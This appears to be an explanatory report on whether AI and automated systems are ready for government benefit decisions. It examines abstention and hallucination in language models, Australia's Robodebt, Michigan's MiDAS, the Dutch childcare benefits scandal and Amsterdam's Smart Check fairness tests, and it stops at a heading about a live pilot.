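# Is AI ready for complex government decisions? The evidence on early deployment

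## What makes an administrative decision hard to automate

In an administrative decision, a public body applies law or policy to a particular person or organisation, for example by granting a disability benefit or cancelling a research grant. Lawyers call this work adjudication when the body must find out what happened and then apply the law to it. Governments now use software for parts of this work. Some programs only check earnings against a limit, others estimate which claims are likely to be fraudulent, and the newest can summarise a medical file or draft the letter telling a claimant the result.

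In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, says the benefits of automating administrative decisions include speed, lower cost, an audit trail that reviewers can follow, and consistency across more cases than any official could keep in mind. He also warns that the state may become less responsive to individual circumstances. How much responsiveness could be lost depends on what the decision involves.

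### One claim from application to appeal

Colm, an invented claimant, is a delivery driver in Derry with a damaged back. He applies for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits the work they can do. The official who handles his claim works from *Principles of decision making and Evidence* (2017), the Department for Communities' manual for benefits staff in Northern Ireland. It requires the official to consider the evidence, establish the facts from it, and apply the law to those facts, in that order.

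Colm's application includes a form and a record of his social insurance contributions, which the Department gets from the tax authority. Software can fetch the record and do the sums, but the record may be incomplete. In one example from the manual, a man failed the contribution test because of a year in which he had 48 unemployment credits and had spent the remaining weeks on holiday. He asked for credits for the missing weeks, and an official granted two, which changed the refusal to an award.

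Fact-finding is harder to automate. The Department sends Colm an appointment for a medical examination and he does not turn up. He says that the letter came after the appointment date and that he could not have managed the bus anyway. Somebody has to find out whether this is true. The Department might use a machine here to score his claim for extra checks, or to summarise his doctor's letters for the official.

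The next step is to apply the law. If Colm missed the examination without good cause, the law treats him as able to work and his claim will generally fail. If he attends, he needs 15 points on a test of what he can and cannot do. A program can compare a total with 15, but the total depends on a health professional's examination and somebody's interpretation of it.

Colm next receives a letter with the result. If it gives no reasons, he has a month to ask for them. The Department should reply within 14 days, or as soon as practicable afterwards, with a statement specific to his case that sets out the law and how the official applied it. A language model could draft that statement, but a fluent draft might not give the official's actual grounds for the decision. Colm can ask the Department to revise the decision and then appeal to a tribunal. He cannot appeal separately against the finding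 that he lacked good cause, but he can challenge it when he appeals the refusal. If a machine supplied that finding, the reasons need to disclose it, or he will not know what to contest.

### Rules, standards and discretion

The 15-point threshold is a rule that fixes the outcome in advance, while "good cause" is a standard that needs judgement. No statute defines "good cause". The Department for Communities tells officials to ask whether the facts would probably have led a reasonable person to act as the claimant did. It mentions the claimant's health, the information he received and any postal delay.

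Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to weigh circumstances instead of applying a fixed rule. An agency with a discretionary power may not "fetter" it, which roughly means it may not decide in advance to ignore the circumstances of individual cases. This makes discretion difficult to write into software. In New South Wales, Australia, Revenue NSW has a discretionary power to take unpaid fines out of people's bank accounts, and it used an automated system to do so. The NSW Ombudsman investigated, and iTnews's *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* reported that the agency acted unlawfully and in some cases emptied the accounts of vulnerable people between 2016 and 2019, before it made technical changes. The Ombudsman accepted that machines can improve accuracy and consistency, and did not object to their use as such.

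People often say that machines miss the nuance in cases like these. "Nuance" is too vague to test, but it covers four abilities that an agency can test separately, using cases it already knows how to handle properly.

One difficulty is noticing that a fact is missing. An official who cannot establish the facts either way may ask for more evidence. Social Security Scotland's *Child Disability Payment decision making guide* tells staff to explore gaps and inconsistencies, and not to take them as proof that the person's account is wrong. Sometimes the law requires the opposite. For one question about education in Jobseeker's Allowance claims, officials in Northern Ireland must assume that the missing evidence would count against the claimant. So a system has to detect each gap and apply the right legal rule to it. Where an official would ask for more evidence, a system can abstain, which means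 declining to decide because the facts are insufficient and identifying what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour in language models, also counts a reply as abstention if it points out the problem in the question. Models often do neither. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a critique of legal benchmarks, cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models assumed a value for an omitted fact without saying so, and went on to answer, 41.1% of the time.

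Officials must also weigh conflicting evidence. They decide on the balance of probability, meaning whether something is more likely than not. In another of the manual's examples, a claimant with back pain says he could not travel to his medical examination by public transport, then mentions that he takes the bus a similar distance to his parents' house every day. The official decides that the stated reason is not enough on its own. A tester could plant contradictions like this in a file and see whether the machine finds them, and whether it gives a first-hand statement more weight than hearsay.

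It is harder to score how well a machine applies a vague standard, because two careful officials may disagree about whether a late letter excuses Colm. A fair test would compare the machine with a range of experienced officials and look separately at the cases where those officials agree.

The remaining ability is recognising when a rule does not apply to a case. Suppose the computer shows "did not attend" against Colm's name, but the office had cancelled the appointment. He then cannot have failed to attend, so staff do not need to ask whether he had good cause. The Department for Communities tells staff to look into any sign that the claimant had contacted the office beforehand. A program that reads only the attendance field will miss the cancellation and treat Colm as having failed to attend.

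### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system applies "if this, then that" conditions that people wrote, and learns nothing from data. It suits the contribution test. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models on unemployment claims, credits the legal expert systems of earlier decades with deferring when a required fact was unavailable. But experts had to translate statutes into code provision by provision, and the programs failed when the law changed or a case fell outside the expected pattern. A rule-based system also defers only if it is programmed to, and a programmer can just as easily write code that treats a blank as a zero. If the code or data is wrong, the system repeats the same error in every affected case.

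A risk score is a number, usually learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. It would compare Colm with earlier claimants who resembled him on the recorded variables, but it would not establish what happened to his letter. The characteristic failure is the false positive, a correct claim or innocent person wrongly flagged, which is more common than one might expect when fraud is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a score flags 160 of them along with 5% of the honest claims. It flags 490 honest people, so its precision, the share of flagged cases that are wrong or fraudulent, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

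Scores can also predict the wrong thing. *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (Green, 2025) describes social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who often ignored a score meant to help them choose which families to investigate. The score predicted children's safety over two years, but the social workers were worried about immediate danger.

A language model learns from a large body of text to produce new text, so it can answer questions and write or summarise documents. Nobody has to code the statute by hand, and the model can work with Colm's explanation in his own words. But its output reads smoothly whether or not the file supports it. The OECD, in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, warns governments about hallucinations, which are made-up facts that seem credible, and gives the example of a public chatbot that lists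 services that do not exist. In a case file, an omission may do as much damage. If a summary leaves out the late letter, Colm loses his benefit even though every sentence in the summary is true.

Agencies commonly respond to these difficulties by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve what the machine proposes. But reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some government systems make this worse because, as the OECD notes, they require officials to write a justification whenever they go against the machine's advice, so agreeing is less work. Green adds that explanations attached to the advice tend to raise people's trust in it even when it is wrong.

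### When a deployment is premature

In this report, a deployment is premature if an agency uses a system in real decisions before anyone has shown that the whole process, people included, at least matches what it replaces in accuracy, fairness and the chance to correct errors. The comparison is with the existing office, including its backlog and the inconsistency of its officials. Green proposes a similar but stricter standard, which requires evidence before adoption that the tool is reliable for its purpose, that workers find it useful and that it improves human decisions. A tool that halved the wait without changing accuracy could meet the first standard but fail Green's.

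*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that if a program hands the cases it declines to somebody else, the fair measure is how well the two do together. Imagine an office whose staff decide 100 claims and get 6 wrong. It brings in a program that decides 70 of them, gets 2 wrong and passes the other 30 to staff. Those 30 are the difficult ones, and the office has cut its staff because of the new program, so they get 5 wrong. The office now makes 7 errors instead of 6, even though the program has a coverage of 70% and an error rate under 3% on the claims it decides.

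Averages can also hide unfairness. Norway automated its child benefit so that most recipients get it without applying, but the OECD reports that the rest had to apply by hand, and that this burden fell disproportionately on people with low incomes. Whether people can get errors corrected needs to be checked separately. A fall in appeals is weak evidence that they can, because people also stop appealing when they cannot tell what a decision was based on.

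High test scores do not show that a system can handle these difficulties. Green points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that a program may be a worse lawyer than a person with the same bar exam score. According to Afane and colleagues, the main legal benchmarks also all assume that the question contains enough information to answer it. Real claimants leave things out because they don't know which facts matter.

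Rapid progress is a better argument for optimism. It also weakens some of the evidence above, because a 2025 model's failure is weak evidence about the model an agency buys today. But abstention has not reliably improved with other abilities. *AbstentionBench* found that making models larger helped little, and that training them to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even though it raised their scores on reasoning tests. Yang and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that incomplete prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to lose performance when the model or the prompt changed, so an agency that switches to a stronger model has to repeat its tests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that models often answer correctly from memory when the supplied text is insufficient, but general knowledge can't supply facts such as the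 date Colm's letter arrived, which no training text contains.

Waiting for proof also harms people. Colm may have no income while his claim sits in a queue, and if a tested program could have paid him weeks earlier, the delay has cost him money he was legally entitled to. The OECD lists inaction among the risks of government AI and criticizes governments for focusing so much on preventing harm that they put off high-benefit, low-risk uses. Checking Colm's contribution record looks like such a use, provided he can dispute the record. Judging his excuse doesn't look low-risk in the same way, and a system's success at checking records is very little evidence that it can judge excuses well.

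### How widely governments use these systems

International figures are already old. In the OECD's 2023 index, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% to improve how they design and implement policy. A 2024 National Audit Office survey, cited by Sales, found that few British public bodies used AI widely but 70% were piloting or planning it. The Public Law Project gives a narrower, more relevant count in *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Its register held 55 algorithmic tools used in administrative decision-making as of 2025.

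The United States publishes the most detail because federal agencies must list their AI "use cases", which range from research projects to tools that help process claims. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the total at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 across 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports nearly the same total, but across 56 agencies and with growth of 105%. The growth rates differ because Global Government Forum puts the 2024 total at 1,757, while Brookings' figures imply about 2,100.

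Either growth rate overstates the change in actual use. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changed reporting (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). By Global Government Forum's count, only 1,818 use cases, about half of the government-wide total, had reached a pilot or full deployment. General chatbots have spread faster. An official at the White House budget office said more than three quarters of the large agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees.

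Few of the listed uses come close to adjudication. The Social Security Administration reported 17 that support service delivery and benefits processing. Across the government, Brookings found 445 "high-impact" uses, about 12% of the total. The label applies to AI whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow, and many agencies relied on it when they ruled that a use was not high-impact. For example, if an official refuses Colm after reading an AI summary that omits the late letter, the agency can truthfully report that a person made the decision.

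The inventory entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the information that the budget office requires about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals. For most of these systems, an outsider therefore cannot tell from the inventory whether deployment was premature. Agencies may have run the tests without reporting them, and several added detail to their inventories around a compliance deadline in April 2026.

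## Robodebt and Michigan's automated fraud findings

Two of the best-known failures of automated benefit administration, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, involved rule-based software that did not learn from data. Under Robodebt, the Australian government pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in 2013, partly to find fraud. The lawyer Raymond Sun, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls Robodebt "not technically an AI system".

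So neither case can show whether a language model would judge Colm's excuse well, but both are relevant because an agency that buys a better program still has to decide what the program does when a fact is missing and who finds out if the results are bad. Years of litigation and, in Australia, a public inquiry with access to internal emails have shown outsiders in unusual detail how these two governments handled those decisions.

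### How averaging created false debts

Australia assesses income-support payments each fortnight. Recipients report what they earned that fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office's data, however, gave earnings for the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, wanted to use these annual figures to find people who had under-reported their earnings as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

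The software spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported at the time. If the two did not match, the department sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income, which could mean finding payslips from a job she had left years before. If she did not answer or could not produce evidence, the department treated the average as her real income. It then recalculated her past payments and billed her for the difference.

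This example is illustrative and uses simplified benefit rates. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in that time, so she owes nothing. The software, however, averages her annual income of A$19,500 to A$750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100, the software calculates that each payment was too high by 0.6 × (750 − 100) = A$390, which makes a debt of A$5,070 over 13 fortnights.

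Errors like this one don't cancel out across many recipients. People tend to claim benefits in the part of the year when they earn least, so the annual average is usually higher than what they earned while claiming. Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay every fortnight, but many recipients don't have steady pay. The researcher who analysed the method for the public inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to these errors, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

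Officials had averaged income before Robodebt, and the practice was not always unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of its findings. The Commission found that officials had averaged income relatively seldom before the scheme. They usually had the recipient's agreement and other information that made the answer reliable, such as her confirmation that her pay had been regular. Robodebt dropped this safeguard. A mismatch between annual and fortnightly figures shows only that something needs explaining, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, so any gap in the evidence counted against her.

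### The warnings officials received

By the end of 2014 Human Services had good reasons to abandon the idea. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy and law, had advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services had also compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed. A difference of a few dollars would count towards that figure, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. But Human Services planned to bill people for exact sums, and the Commission concluded that averaging gave overwhelmingly inaccurate results.

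Human Services responded by changing its description of the scheme, which still depended on averaging. In January 2015 a manager removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from a draft briefing for the minister, along with the reference to a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee that March stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The department then ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60% of them did not respond to the department, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. This was probably the trial's most important result, because the scheme used the average when people did not respond. The full programme began on 1 July anyway. In November an official recorded that a draft brief on the pilot would not go to the head of the department. The Commission could not tell whether she had heard the results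 orally or had never received them, and criticised her management in either case.

Complaints grew quickly once the online system was running in July 2016. The department defended itself with figures showing that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the department had used averaging to calculate some of the debts, and any false debts this produced were counted in the 80%.

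Appeals helped some individuals but did not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, set aside some averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it decided that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the calculation. Human Services did not appeal and continued to raise debts in the same way. One of its managers later accepted that not appealing was an admission that the decision was correct. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with significant legal conclusions, so that other recipients and their lawyers would have access to rulings like this one.

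The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him. When he asked further questions, it sent him that advice along with newer advice that contradicted it, and gave what the Commission called a dishonest explanation. The Ombudsman gave substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments later cited his report to defend the scheme. Human Services also commissioned a report from the consultancy PwC, but its head decided not to take delivery of it when the draft was critical.

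The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring an averaged debt unlawful. It announced the scheme's end in May 2020.

### What Robodebt cost

Published counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. *Fearful and forceless*, an opinion piece by Jones, puts the debts raised between July 2015 and November 2019 at A$1.73 billion, against 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, a smaller group because not everyone who received a bill paid it. When the government promised refunds in 2020, it cited 470,000 debts, and one person could have several. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the current government refers more loosely to over 500,000 victims.

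The Commission was also aware of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 the minister for Human Services knew of at least two such deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review. The evidence does not establish how many deaths the scheme caused. The Commission faulted both departments for not treating even the known cases as a reason to examine the whole scheme.

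Compensation came late and was small at first. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement to cover interest and legal costs, separately from the refunds, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that more than half of those who received a payment got less than A$300, and one in four got less than A$50. The claimants' lawyers later appealed, and the government agreed to a second settlement. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment would be roughly A$3,800. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments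 between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

Holding individuals to account took almost as long. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, while the departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence and criminal courts cannot hear key admissions that witnesses made during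 the investigation.

Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the other four were cleared, including Scott Morrison, the minister for Social Services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for failing to ask why the legal position had apparently changed, and concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The two findings aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without acting corruptly.

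Robodebt was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years. In September 2019 the agency reported that it had spent A$606 million and recouped A$785 million, an apparent gain of A$179 million. But the government had to return about A$750 million of the money it had collected.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives the eventual cost as A$565 million. This seems to be net of about A$406 million in real savings, since Money magazine puts the agencies' costs at A$971 million. Adding the 2026 settlement of up to A$548.5 million raises the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much higher total of more than A$2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the two class-action settlements if the first is valued at A$1.87 billion, including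 refunds and cancelled debts. The lower total better measures the scheme's cost to taxpayers, because the government was never entitled to the money it refunded or the debts it cancelled.

### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of fraud, a more serious accusation than Robodebt's, on similar evidence. The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, it let MiDAS issue fraud findings in many cases without an official looking at the file.

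MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported, and flagged discrepancies. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported theirs by the week. According to claimants who sued in federal court, the system used "income spreading", which divided the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. For example, a man might earn $700 a week for seven weeks, lose his job, and truthfully report no earnings for the remaining six weeks of the quarter. The system would spread his $4,900 over all 13 weeks, at about $377 a week, so he would appear to have hidden income in each of the six weeks he claimed benefits.

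Robodebt only raised debts, but MiDAS also decided whether claimants had been dishonest. Fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, which wage records do not show, so the system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire. It asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. They had ten days to reply, but the agency often sent the questionnaire to online accounts they had no reason to check because they had stopped claiming months or years earlier. The system could record a finding of fraud if they did not reply or if they chose certain answers.

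A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and could also owe a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 12% a year. The bill for a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could reach $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect by taking part of a claimant's wages or seizing their tax refund, and some people learned of the accusation only when this happened.

### Counting the wrongly accused in Michigan

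Under pressure from lawsuits and federal officials, the agency re-examined its findings. It published the results of a first review in late 2016 and of a larger one in August 2017.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Made by MiDAS alone, larger review | 40,195 | about 34,000 (85%) |
| Made with some human involvement, larger review | 22,589 | about 10,000 (44%) |

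This explains why published totals range from about 20,000 to more than 40,000. The lowest total covers only the first review. The software made about 34,000 findings alone, and including those in which staff took part brings the total to about 44,000. News reports often round that to 40,000. The larger review appears to include the cases from the first, so adding the two would count many cases twice. All of these totals count findings, so they overstate the number of people if some claimants had more than one.

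The larger review upheld only about 15% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone. Some of the other claimants may still have owed money, because an honest mistake on a form can lead to an overpayment. But the agency had accused them of fraud and set their penalties accordingly.

By August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sought compensation for the harm in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a case that began in 2015. The state argued that they could not sue it for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022. It held that people could seek damages under the state constitution if the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

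### Whether the fault lay with the software

A defender of automation could argue that the software in both cases followed officials' instructions, and that the officials had chosen a bad rule. Much of the evidence supports this. In Robodebt's first year, while the online system was still being developed, staff were already averaging incomes manually on a far larger scale than before. Lawyers had identified the legal problem before the online system existed. People, not software, rewrote the briefing and withheld advice from the Ombudsman.

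If this is right, it also counts against the popular remedy of adding human review. Sun sums up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but Robodebt had people in it for much of its life. In early 2017 the minister introduced a manual step before the department could calculate a debt from averaged income. By 2018 the department was bringing in staff from labour-hire companies because it no longer expected recipients to complete almost all the reviews online. None of this made the debts lawful. An official who averages the income of the woman in the example above gets the same A$390 as the computer. A reviewer would have protected her only if he had the time to look for evidence of her actual pay and the authority to drop the case if he found none.

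The reply is weaker on scale, because officials were responsible for the rule but would have struggled to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without automation. Before Robodebt, data matching turned up roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated only about 20,000 of them because each one took time. The online system was supposed to remove that limit by having recipients supply the facts, with averaged income as the fallback. Estimates in late 2016 put its capacity at 20,000 notices a week.

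In Michigan, 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some human involvement. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, and it suggests that removing people led to more errors. It isn't proof, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence of fraud. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud, so putting some staff back into the process would not have been enough.

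Better technology could have prevented some of these errors. With pay data for each fortnight, even a simple rule-based program could have made Robodebt's comparison correctly. A language model might have detected that a woman's benefit began when her wages stopped, and sent her a question about it before anyone calculated a debt. But this could not have helped people who never saw the question if the department still treated their silence as evidence.

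Both deployments were premature by this report's definition, but Robodebt is more worrying in one respect because Human Services had run the obvious tests before the launch. It knew that averaged debts rarely matched manual ones and that most people in the pilot had not responded. A legal duty to test would therefore have achieved little unless someone outside the department had seen the results and had the power to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) partly addressed this by recommending that the government consider giving an independent body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

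## Risk scores for benefit claimants in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States

Most risk scores come from models trained on past cases, unlike the rule-based software in Australia and Michigan. Agencies mostly use the scores to choose whom to check and leave the checking to staff, so a score looks safer than a program that issues debts automatically. Its actual safety depends on which cases the model was trained on and what happens to people after the score flags them.

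### Learning from old investigations

To build a score, an agency collects cases in which investigators reached a conclusion and labels each one, for example "error" or "no error". It adds facts it held before the investigation, such as the claimant's age or how often she has moved. A training program then searches for the combination of these facts that best separates the two groups. When a new claim arrives, the model gives it a score, often between 0 and 1, and the agency checks the claims above some threshold.

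The labels record what investigators found, and investigators don't check every claim. Suppose two districts have 1,000 claims each, and 50 claims in each district are wrong. Investigators distrust the first district, so they check 400 claims there and 100 in the second, picking at random within each. They find 20 errors in the first district and 5 in the second. If the agency labels every unchecked claim as correct, its data show an error rate of 2% in the first district and 0.5% in the second. A model trained on these data will score people in the first district as four times as risky, although the true error rate is 5% in both.

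Using only the checked claims would fix this example, because 20 out of 400 and 5 out of 100 are both 5%. That works only because the investigators picked claims at random within each district, but real investigators follow tips and hunches. If they check one group on slight suspicion and another only when something looks badly wrong, the second group will have the higher error rate in the records. The training program can't separate the effects of such habits from real differences between claimants. Retraining the model on claims it picked will make the problem worse, unless the agency also checks some claims at random.

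Leaving out sensitive facts such as nationality is not enough, because other features can stand in for them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how journalists tested a welfare risk score from Rotterdam on anonymised data. A non-Dutch mother struggling for money had one of the riskiest profiles, especially if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The test doesn't show whether such women made more mistakes or investigators had scrutinised them more closely. Rotterdam could not answer this, because it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

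### Why most flags can be false

Even with good labels, precision stays low when errors are rare. It can fall well below the 25% in the earlier example if a model flags a larger share of correct claims. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims (5%) are wrong, and a model flags 70% of the wrong claims and 20% of the correct ones. It finds 350 errors, misses 150 and produces 1,900 false flags, so its precision is 350 out of 2,250, or about 16%.

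This model finds errors about three times as often as random checks, which would find them 5% of the time, but five out of six people it flags have correct claims.

Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all claims that are wrong) as well as on the model. If 24% of the 10,000 claims were wrong, the same model would flag 1,680 wrong claims and 1,520 correct ones, for a precision of about 53%. A vendor's precision figure for one benefit therefore can't be applied to another. The agency can raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but then it usually misses more errors.

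Whether 16% is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. Making 1,900 unnecessary short phone calls may be acceptable to get 350 corrections, but it probably isn't acceptable to wrongly freeze 1,900 people's payments or demand that they repay everything they have received.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance from the tax administration towards the cost of childcare, but generally have to pay part of the cost themselves. Between 2005 and 2019 the administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, by an early estimate, and more have since come forward for compensation. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

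From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose benefit applications for staff to check by hand. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its inputs. Staff could not see why an application had received a high score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

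Other families came under suspicion without any risk score. In 2013 officials set up a team to look for childcare providers that enabled fraud, and the team tended to treat all of a suspect provider's clients as suspects too. It presumed that 80% of them were guilty, though the tax administration had no figures to support this. In April 2014 it classified 317 clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters. Almost all of them had dual nationality. A judge had found no fraud at the agency in 2012. An estimated 2,200 families suffered from investigations of this type.

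The law, and how officials and judges interpreted it, determined the size of the bills. A parent who had not paid her full share of the cost, or could not prove that she had, lost the whole allowance. For example, a mother who received €9,000 and left €200 of her own contribution unpaid could owe all €9,000. The 2005 act on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld full repayment until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax administration could consider whether a demand was proportionate. By then, about 8,000 parents had got into trouble over small mistakes such as a missing signature.

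Officials made repayment harder for some parents by labelling them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The tax administration let other debtors pay what they could afford for two years and then stopped collecting the rest, but parents with this label were excluded. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000, though it is unclear whether staff followed the advice.

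A model that ignored nationality would have removed one source of discrimination but done little about the repayment rule. A more accurate model could have done more damage under that rule, because a parent with a missing signature had made an error. Flagging her was technically correct, but she could lose a year's allowance over it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

When Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for screening new social assistance applications, it wanted to avoid another disaster of this kind, the newspaper Trouw reported in a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. City staff already screened applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Smart Check would take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of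 the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own caseworkers.

The city gave its documents and code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that worked on the story with Trouw and MIT Technology Review. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which, roughly, adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. None of its 15 features was a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnicity, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

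The training data came from the city's past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. So the model learned from a population very unlike the one it would screen, and partly from staff opinions about what deserved a closer look.

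Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
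| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. All four are reasonable definitions of fairness. The city chose the second, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the fourth too focused on the model's efficiency.

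The city could not have satisfied all four. The figures in the table imply that the labels marked about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as deserving investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When the underlying rates differ, no model that makes false flags can equalise every measure. The earlier example shows why. If a model catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct claims in both of two groups, its flags will be right 16% of the time in a group with a 5% error rate and 28% in a group with a 10% rate. Reducing one bias did increase another in Amsterdam, but Lighthouse Reports overstates the point when it says this will always happen.

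By the city's own measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed to treat non-Dutch applicants slightly better than Dutch ones.

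The city tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among the cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the investigation-worthy label in the data used to retrain the model. The two groups then had almost the same share of false flags when the model was run on the old applications. But the city did not try to correct other biases, and the existing bias against full-time parents grew.

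### The live pilot

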